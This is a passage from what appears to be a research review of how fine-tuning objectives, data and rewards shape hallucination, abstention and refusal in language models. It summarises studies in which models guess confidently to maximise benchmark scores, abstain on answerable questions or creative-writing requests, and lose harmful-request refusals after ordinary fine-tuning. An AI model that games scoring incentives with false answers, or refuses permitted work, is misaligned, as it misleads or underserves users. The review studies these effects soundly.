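Becker and colleagues started from 3,468 chat prompts with human-written answers and a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base. In their main method, Recall Rewrite, GPT-5-mini splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims met this criterion. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with an abstention if too little is left.

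They compared Recall Rewrite with SFT on the original answers and with three other ways of preparing the data. All versions used the same likelihood loss and so minimised forward KL, but towards different targets. The models wrote biographies of 500 people and described 500 other entities from the WildHalu benchmark. Automatic checkers compared each claim with Wikipedia or search results. In the table, the number of unsupported claims is calculated from the other figures.

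| Training answers | Abstentions, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Unsupported claims, biographies | Supported, biographies (%) | Supported, WildHalu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0 | 76.6 |
| Base model's own (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0 | 73.0 |
| Base model's own, fact-checked | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3 | 80.1 |
| Original, minus low-probability claims | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1 | 81.2 |
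| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2 | 84.2 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims in the biographies, but also half of the supported ones, mostly by abstaining on half of the people. Removing low-probability claims cut unsupported claims by only a third, but with hardly any loss of supported ones.

Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts every abstention as fully correct. On biographies, this score rose from 34.1 to 76.4. Excluding abstentions, it would have risen to about 52, partly because the model no longer wrote about the people it knew least about.

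Training on a model's own answers reduced forgetting in experiments by Chen and colleagues, but FLAME did not help with false answers. The base model's answers contain falsehoods, and SFT teaches the model to repeat them.

The best evidence about the cause comes from another experiment that varied the share of known claims in the training answers. Each version used the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 abstentions.

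| Known claims in training (%) | Abstentions, biographies | Supported, biographies (%) | Supported, WildHalu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 214 | 51.8 | 84.7 |
| 50 | 13 | 39.5 | 78.7 |
| 0 | 4 | 39.1 | 79.0 |

All three runs used the same objective, so the data must account for the difference. The effect is not proportional to the share of known claims, since going from half known claims to none changed little. Becker and colleagues could not control the number of claims per answer, which also fell from 16.5 to 12.6 across the three versions.

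They also tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B after each stage of training. The SFT checkpoint made about 10,500 unsupported claims in its biographies, the DPO checkpoint about 6,200, and the final RL checkpoint about 4,500. Supported claims stayed near 5,000, while abstentions rose from 9 to 200 and then 229. On WildHalu, the share of supported claims hardly changed. Each stage changed the data as well as the objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the divergence. But if false answers came mainly from mode-seeking training, we would expect unsupported claims to rise after SFT, and in the biographies they fell.

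### More abstentions, right and wrong

UnknownBench tests abstention with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones rest on a false premise or mention something that does not exist. Becker and colleagues report precision and recall, which can be used to calculate how often each model abstained on each kind of question.

| Question set | Unanswerable, original SFT (%) | Unanswerable, Recall Rewrite (%) | Answerable, original SFT (%) | Answerable, Recall Rewrite (%) |
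|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57 | 64 | 12 | 23 |
| Invented concepts | 44 | 66 | 12 | 27 |
| Real questions with an invented noun | 51 | 79 | 24 | 47 |

Recall Rewrite made the model abstain more often on everything. The model's overall accuracy at separating the two kinds of question rose by 3.8 points on invented concepts and 2.6 on invented nouns, but fell by 1.8 on false premises. It also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average on four general benchmarks fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9.

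### True facts that lead to false answers

The idea behind Recall Rewrite comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when SFT teaches a model new facts. They used short questions about people, places and works, paired with correct answers. To find out which questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer, they asked it each one with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct.

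They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the dataset that consists of known facts the model has fitted, and $u$ is the share that consists of unknown facts it has fitted. Suppose half the facts in the dataset are unknown. If training stops when the model has fitted all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, the predicted accuracy is 40.1%. If training continues until the model has fitted everything, the predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

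Fine-tuning on unknown facts also damaged recall of facts that the model had previously recalled well. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model only on unknown facts, then tested it on questions that the original model had always answered correctly with greedy decoding. Its accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. A model trained only on facts that the original model already recalled well stayed above 98%. Occasionally sampling an unlikely answer could hardly explain such a large drop, so SFT must have changed the model's most likely answer to many of the questions.

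These false answers were not in the data, so they came from the way the network generalised rather than from a mass-covering objective preserving harmful content. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which words from newly learned answers also became more probable in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that new facts interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the model already knew peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When the new facts were about invented names that resembled real ones, the model forgot more as the number of new facts grew. When the names were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even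 after a million new facts. If SFT had taught the model to answer regardless of what it knew, the facts about random codes should have caused similar forgetting.

Adding a penalty for moving away from a copy of the model saved after one pass through the known facts reduced the drop to about 2 points. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. The penalty is a forward KL from the saved copy to the model being trained, so both parts of the loss were mass-covering. Adding a second target therefore prevented most of the drop without changing the direction of the divergence. In a more realistic test on 15,000 general instructions, the penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

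### What models copy on unfamiliar questions

Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Errors on questions it could never answer may need a different explanation. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a model's replies to such questions resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

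In one test, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions approached the distribution of correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions, whether that was an even spread over A, B, C and D or half B and half C.

They also trained models on trivia with "I don't know" as the answer to some questions. The model learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar if those training questions were the unfamiliar ones, but not if the same number were chosen at random. This may explain why 302 abstentions had such different effects in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. Unfamiliarity was a good sign that the right reply was an abstention when all the other answers contained only known facts, but a much weaker one when they also contained unknown facts.

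The likelihood loss can produce this behaviour directly. Suppose a model cannot tell 100 unfamiliar training questions apart, and 40 have the answer "I don't know" while the other 60 each have a different name. The distribution that minimises the loss gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 and each name 0.01. On a new unfamiliar question, a model sampling from this distribution would give a name 60% of the time, nearly always the wrong one. This is hedging in the report's sense, although none of the training answers is false. Greedy decoding would hide it by choosing "I don't know" every time.

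Whether RL on the same kind of question teaches a model to guess or to abstain depends on the reward. Kang and colleagues used PPO with two reward schemes, both of which gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned −3, guessing was always at least as good as abstaining, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0, answering was worthwhile only if the answer had more than a 60% chance of being right, and the model abstained more as questions became less familiar.

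### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Sometimes the training answers do contain claims with no basis in the prompt. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, most directly tested whether mass-covering training then causes invented content. They studied a model that wrote headlines for news articles. When they read 300 human-written headlines from the training data, 35% contained facts missing from the text the model had to summarise. For example, one headline said a software upgrade would arrive on Thursday, but the text did not mention a day.

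A likelihood loss pushes the model to give every training headline some probability. If a model fits 99% of them perfectly but gives the other 1% zero probability, its forward KL is infinite, while its total variation from the data is only 0.01. Total variation is hard to optimise for text, so Kang and Hashimoto approximated it by removing some examples from the likelihood loss.

Their method, loss truncation, first trains the model normally, then keeps a running estimate of the distribution of losses and skips the examples with the highest losses. This works because headlines with outside facts are harder to predict. Their average loss was 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and more than 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 contained outside facts.

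Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each generated headline appeared in the article. The truncated model generated many headlines, and a selection step picked one at random from the most probable tenth.

| Source of headlines | Average factual rating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, unrestricted sampling | 2.96 |
| Ordinary model, two most likely tokens only | 3.29 |
| Ordinary model, most likely tokens totalling 40% | 3.42 |
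| Ordinary model, beam search | 3.51 |
| Human writers | 3.63 |
| Truncated model with selection | 3.79 |

Beam search looks for a high-probability headline by extending several candidates at once. The gap between 2.96 and 3.79 exaggerates the effect of truncation, because restricting the ordinary model's samples also raised its rating. The two restricted versions, which scored 3.29 and 3.42, are the closest comparisons because they had about the same entropy as the truncated model with selection. But they don't isolate the effect of truncation, since the ordinary model was never tested with the same selection step. Truncation alone raised the human-judged quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and reduced diversity from 0.98 to 0.88, but it was not rated separately for factual accuracy.

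The result supports the hedging claim for data that contain unsupported content. The truncated loss is still forward KL, but its target leaves out the hardest examples, so the result does not show that removing unsupported content requires a mode-seeking objective. The models were also small recurrent networks, an older design than today's transformers.

### A lower bound on falsehood

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must state falsehoods at a rate close to the share of training statements that occur only once, even if its training data contains no errors.

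Suppose a training set contains a million statements about what particular people had for lunch, 200,000 of which occur exactly once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the statements in new text from the same source would be missing from the training set. A calibrated model must give unseen statements at least roughly that much probability. But it cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

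With $m$ for the share of statements seen once, their bound is

$$\text{falsehood rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3\rho}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6 \ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents, $\rho$ is the largest possible ratio of facts to plausible falsehoods, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million documents, one fact for every million falsehoods and $\delta = 0.01$, the last two terms are about 0.0003 and 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model must then state a falsehood at least 19% of the time. If miscalibration is 0.05, the minimum falls to about 14%.

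The proof assumes that documents are independent samples from a fixed source, and that each contains at most one fact of this kind and no falsehoods. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, though Kalai and Vempala relax this last condition in other versions. The bound does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, and it does not imply that a model will invent references to books that the training text mentions many times.

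In this framework, a model is "calibrated" if, among statements it generates with a given probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability. This is different from the ECE of a model's answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework also defines a fact as any statement the source could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

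*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. Suppose each question asks for a person's birthday, with one right answer and 364 wrong ones, and 20% of the training examples give the birthday of someone whose birthday is given only once. With 100 million examples, a calibrated model must give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, that minimum falls to 8%, because the formula makes a larger allowance for chance.

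"Why Language Models Hallucinate" summarises its theorem as saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is less precise than the theorem, which counts training examples instead of distinct facts. If 20 people appear once and 80 people appear ten times each, 20% of the facts appear once, but they make up only 20 of 820 examples, or 2.4%. The model could also memorise the birthdays that appear once, so the errors the theorem guarantees are about people missing from the training data.

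Likelihood training should produce calibration in this sense for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for semantic calibration. Here the adjustment that would reduce the loss is to rescale the total probability of the answers the model rates as likely.

In this setting, mass-covering training does cause false answers, and a mode-seeking objective would prevent them. A model that only repeats lunches from the training data, in their true proportions, never states a falsehood. Its reverse KL to the distribution of true statements is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it leaves out the unseen truths. A model that spreads 20% of its probability over all unseen lunches has a finite forward KL and an infinite reverse KL. But training with reverse KL to the distribution of true statements would require checking whether each generated statement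 is true, which likelihood training does not.

### How abstention escapes the bound

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up answers in a database and abstains on everything else. The bound does not rule out either model, because both are miscalibrated. In the birthday example, suppose the model gives the right dates for people in its training data and abstains on everyone else. It gives "I don't know" the 20% of probability that belongs to unseen birthdays. Its miscalibration is 0.2, which cancels the 20% in the bound.

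The problem remains even if the training text contains many abstentions, because the 20% in the bound already excludes them. To avoid these errors, the model has to abstain more often than the text does. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models, and that they persist through later training largely because tests give no credit for abstaining.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training simple models on 10,000 statements about films. The models predicted each item from the one before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with the false-output rate being lower than the share of facts seen once.

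Deliberately miscalibrating fine-tuned language models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced their false output by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. As in the experiments on known facts, a change to the data reduced falsehoods while the loss stayed the same.

### Where abstention training generalises

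Abstention helps only if the model can recognise the questions it would get wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that whether it can depends on how the false answer arises. If a model knows nothing about an obscure person, it may complete "was born in the city of" with any plausible city. For Barack Obama, it may answer "Chicago", a city strongly associated with him, instead of Honolulu.

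To separate associated from unassociated errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the model and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. On 12,293 prompts, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

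They then fine-tuned the model to abstain on 1,000 errors of one kind and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. The table shows how often it abstained on 200 new questions of each type.

| Errors used in training | New unassociated errors (%) | New associated errors (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82 | 28 | 29.5 |
| Associated | 23.5 | 33 | – |

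After training on unassociated errors, the model abstained about as often on questions it had answered correctly as on those with associated errors, so it had not learned to tell the two apart. Training directly on associated errors barely helped.

A classifier that read the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but managed only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability of the answer token separated associated errors from correct answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49, because the model typically gave both similar probabilities. Associated errors best fit the description of committing to a false answer, and asking the model again would be unlikely to expose them.

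Associated errors are also more common on well-known subjects. They made up 1% of answers about the least popular third of subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular third, while unassociated errors fell from 94% to 34%. Abstention training therefore works best on obscure subjects, and users who ask mainly about famous people and places would benefit less.

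## Reinforcement learning that removed "I don't know"

A model that sometimes abstains can stop doing so during RL. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics and then gave them problems that have no answer. After ordinary training, the models almost never replied "I don't know". When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, three of the four usually did. The paper calls this "refusal".

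### Problems with a missing fact

Shi and colleagues started from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 competition problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make problems unanswerable by deleting a key fact, making it vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something not in the problem, or removing the question. The model could choose the method, or leave a problem unchanged if no method fit.

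In one original problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. The altered version no longer says that the numbers start at 1, so the erased number could also be 37, if the numbers ran from 27 to 44, or 21, if they ran from 18 to 52. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model trained with unanswerable problems wrote that too many combinations fit, and abstained.

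Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of o3-mini's problems to be properly unanswerable. They agreed only moderately, which shows how hard the judgement is. About one in eight of the "unanswerable" training problems was therefore flawed, and training rewarded the model for giving up on any that still had an answer.

### What a tenth of the data changed

Shi and colleagues used PPO to train two pretrained-only models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two chat models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They ended every question with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. The reward was 1 for a right answer to an answerable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. In the ordinary runs every problem was supposed to be answerable, so the reward for "I don't know" was always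 0.

The table compares ordinary RL with RL in which unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the data. The factual questions come from SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy is the average calculated from the separate scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Abstention, unanswerable maths (%) | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions (%) | Accuracy, answerable maths (%) |
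|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

Ordinary RL reduced how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on a separate set of unanswerable word problems, from an already low 30% to 8%.

The unanswerable problems lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on average. The largest losses, up to 10 points, came on a benchmark of only 40 problems. On MATH-500, a larger set, none of the Qwen models lost accuracy.

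The 1.5B model hardly changed when unanswerable questions made up 10% of the data, but at 30% it abstained on about 90% of them. RL can reward only the replies a model samples, so a model that rarely writes "I don't know" may need many more chances to be rewarded for it. This may also be why a 1% share did little for any of the models.

Larger shares also lowered accuracy. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45% on answerable problems and Llama from 36% to 25%. The reward helps to explain this. Suppose a problem has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and the model would solve it with probability $s$ if it had an answer. Abstaining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)s$, so abstaining pays when

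$$\frac{u}{1-u} > s$$

If the model cannot tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones, $u$ is the share of unanswerable problems in training. At 10%, the model maximizes its expected reward by abstaining only on problems it would solve less than 11% of the time, and at 50%, by abstaining on every problem.

The transfer to factual questions is striking because the training data contained only mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they report no results on answerable factual questions, so a model that abstained on every factual question would score just as well. The benchmark accuracies show that the models did not abstain on every mathematics question.

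*I-CALM* (2026), a paper on selective answering, distinguishes questions that nobody could answer from questions that have an answer the model doesn't know. The training here rewarded "I don't know" only on the first kind, and never on a problem that had an answer, however hard it was. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about invented birthdays and other false answers to answerable questions.

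### Why a guess beats an abstention

Suppose a model's best answer is right with probability $p$. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and both errors and abstentions earn 0, guessing earns $p$ on average, so it scores higher than abstaining whenever $p > 0$.

If an error costs $c$ points, guessing pays only when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of $c = 3$, the threshold is 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ on average, so the model should give it. One with a 60% chance earns $0.6 - 1.2 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

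Even when errors aren't penalized, a KL penalty can preserve some abstention, but only if it is strong. Suppose the reference model abstains half the time on a group of hard questions and gets 10% of its answers right, and that training can change how often it answers but can't improve the answers. The optimal abstention rate then depends far more on the penalty's strength, $\beta$, than on its direction. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the rate is 27% under a reverse-KL penalty and 29% under a forward-KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.001, it is practically zero under the reverse penalty and 0.5% under the forward one.

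### The same algorithm with a new reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two reward schemes under the same algorithm, GRPO. In the first, a right answer earned 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earned −1. In the second, "I don't know" earned 0.

GRPO compares several replies to the same question. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the two-level reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from that group. The three-level reward makes the abstentions more likely. In groups that also contained a right answer, abstention became rarer during training, as it should.

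The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions, answered without access to documents. It also includes two SFT runs, one trained only on correct answers and the other trained on data where "I don't know" replaced the answer to any question the model had failed in all 256 attempts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B right (%) | Qwen2.5-7B wrong (%) | Qwen2.5-7B abstained (%) | Llama-3.1-8B right (%) | Llama-3.1-8B wrong (%) | Llama-3.1-8B abstained (%) |
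|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| GRPO, two-level reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| GRPO, three-level reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Giving "I don't know" one more point than a wrong answer cut Qwen's false answers from 70.6% to 12.9% of questions, but it also gave 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions. Llama gave 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones per 100 questions.

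SFT on correct answers removed abstention as completely as the two-level reward did, and produced more false answers. A mass-covering objective therefore fails in the same way when its data never contain "I don't know". Adding abstentions to the SFT data restored abstention, but less selectively than GRPO with the three-level reward did. Of the answers Qwen still gave, 46% were right after this SFT and 59% after the three-level GRPO. For Llama, the figures were 37% and 60%.

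This is strong evidence against the committing claim as an explanation of false answers. Each study kept its algorithm the same, PPO in one and GRPO in the other, and most of the false answers disappeared when the data or the reward was changed to encourage abstaining.

### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to benchmarks. Besides proving a lower bound on falsehood in pretrained models, Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models resemble students in an exam where a blank answer scores nothing. Of ten benchmarks used by prominent leaderboards, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so they will tend to favour models that guess. The proposed remedy is to state a penalty for errors in the question itself.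 (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four commercial models and 4,326 factual questions. As a safeguard, each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. The error rates below are calculated from the rounded published scores.

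| Model | Right, without → with safeguard (%) | Wrong, without → with safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it would lower every model's rank on an accuracy leaderboard. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining every time. Stating the scoring rule was therefore not enough to make the models' estimates of their chances of being right accurate.

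The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a safeguard, but not how much of the original guessing came from such scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the incentive lies in training itself, because RL on outcome rewards selects against partial answers and honest admissions of failure. If so, giving credit for abstention in the reward, as Wei and colleagues did, is a more direct remedy than changing benchmarks.

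*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that the architecture cannot detect when an answer lacks support, so rewarding abstention cannot teach a model when to abstain. The Qwen results contradict this as a general claim. If the model had abstained at random at the same rate, its correct answers would have fallen from 28.6% to about 9%, but they fell only to 18.6%. The claim is more plausible for some false answers about famous subjects, because Cheang and colleagues found that these look much like correct ones inside the model.

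Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a test that states the penalty differs from ordinary use. A model could learn to stop guessing only when the prompt includes a scoring rule.

### Abstention in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, tend to be worse at abstaining than ordinary chat models. An earlier benchmark study, AbstentionBench, found that reasoning training made abstention 24% worse on average, though *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that this average covers only two pairs of models.

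*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, covering six model families, each with a reasoning version and a chat version. The prompt warned that information might be missing. On average, the chat models were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining. The reasoning models also recognised unanswerable questions less reliably than human participants did.

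Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning training, although the paired models also differ in their data. One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, learned to reason through SFT on a larger model's output and was also worse at abstaining than at answering, so the gap isn't specific to RL.

The reasoning models often identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but then continued. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small reasoning models with GRPO and a reward that penalised reasoning that went on after the model had established whether information was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, the reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the data may explain part of the improvement.

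Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reused the unanswerable mathematics problems in a different training scheme. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SFT on examples of abstention, then ran GRPO on data in which about 30% of the problems were unanswerable. On those problems, "I don't know" earned 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly named the missing information. On answerable problems, "I don't know" lost 1 point, while a wrong answer lost none. They report that the model abstained much better on unanswerable questions and did only slightly worse on answerable ones.

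Under this reward, a model that has no hope of solving a problem and can name what seems to be missing gains by abstaining only if the problem is more likely than not to be unanswerable. Under the reward used by Shi and colleagues, any suspicion that it was unanswerable would be enough. The stricter reward teaches a model to spot missing information, but it also scores a wrong answer to a hard, solvable problem higher than an admission of ignorance.

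### When a penalty silences the model

Penalising errors can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token determined whether it answered or abstained.

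Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering on 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. The pressure to abstain on hard questions had spread to easy ones. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median on the easy questions stayed at 1.000.

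The KL penalty ought to pull the model back towards the reference, but its pull depends on the direction of the KL. Let $a$ be the probability of answering and $v$ its log-odds, with $a_0$ and $v_0$ for the reference model. The strength of the pull on $v$ is

$$\text{reverse KL: } \beta\, a(1-a)\,|v - v_0| \qquad\qquad \text{forward KL: } \beta\, |a - a_0|$$

If the reference model answers 88% of the time and the trained model only 0.1%, the pull is about $0.009\beta$ under reverse KL and $0.88\beta$ under forward KL. The reward signal for answering also shrinks in proportion to $a(1-a)$, so under the usual reverse-KL penalty both forces fade together. (Che and colleagues use the opposite names for the two directions.)

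Here the direction of the penalty does matter, at least in theory. But the failure it permits is that the model learns to say "I don't know" to nearly everything, which is the opposite of confident guessing. This failure also comes from the path training takes. Che and colleagues show that if the model could adjust its response to each question separately, it would learn to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones.

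GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group. When only one reply in a group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, this cancels the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 90% to 50%.

The collapse may be uncommon in practice. The experiment used a restricted first token and a mixture of questions designed to trigger it, and Wei and colleagues saw no similar collapse with a penalty of 1. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

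Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question during training, teaching it a confidence score with a calibration reward, and withholding low-confidence answers only once the model is in use. With the 1.5B model, this raised the share of easy questions answered from 47% to about 80%. They read the confidence score from the model's internal activity and have not yet tested the method with confidence that the model states in words.

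## How well refusals hold after training with six objectives

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can refuse fewer of them after fine-tuning on an ordinary task. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports an early case, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained for one pass on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers. Beforehand, GPT-4 rated 0.3% of the model's answers to harmful requests as highly harmful. The share afterwards depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model, and on the batch size, the number of examples in each update.

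| Learning rate | Batch of 16 (%) | Batch of 32 (%) | Batch of 64 (%) | Batch of 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 0.00005 | 46.4 | 37.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 |

Every run used SFT on the same examples, so neither the divergence nor the data can explain why one run produced three times as many harmful answers as another. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead kept the settings fixed and changed the objective.

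### Six objectives on the same tasks

Vennemeyer and colleagues took five chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that already refused most harmful requests, and trained them on school mathematics (the GSM8K dataset), engineering questions, legal reasoning or cybersecurity. Each run updated a small set of added parameters and stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000. With a batch size of 2 and examples of about 200 tokens, that would be roughly 60 to 2,000 updates.

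In the table, $y$ is the task answer, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected answers, and $\Delta = \log q(y_w) - \log q(y_l)$.

| Objective | Loss | What the training adds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | $-\log q(y)$ | Nothing |
| Conditional training | $-\log q(y)$, given a label | A label such as "safe" or "unsafe" before the prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | $-\log q(y)$, given an altered prompt | An explicit request for bad behaviour in half of the prompts |
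| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$ | Unsafe answers among the rejected ones |
| ORPO | $-\log q(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma(\Delta)$ | Unsafe answers among the rejected ones |
| KL penalty | $-\log q(y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(q \Vert q_{\text{ref}})$ | Nothing |

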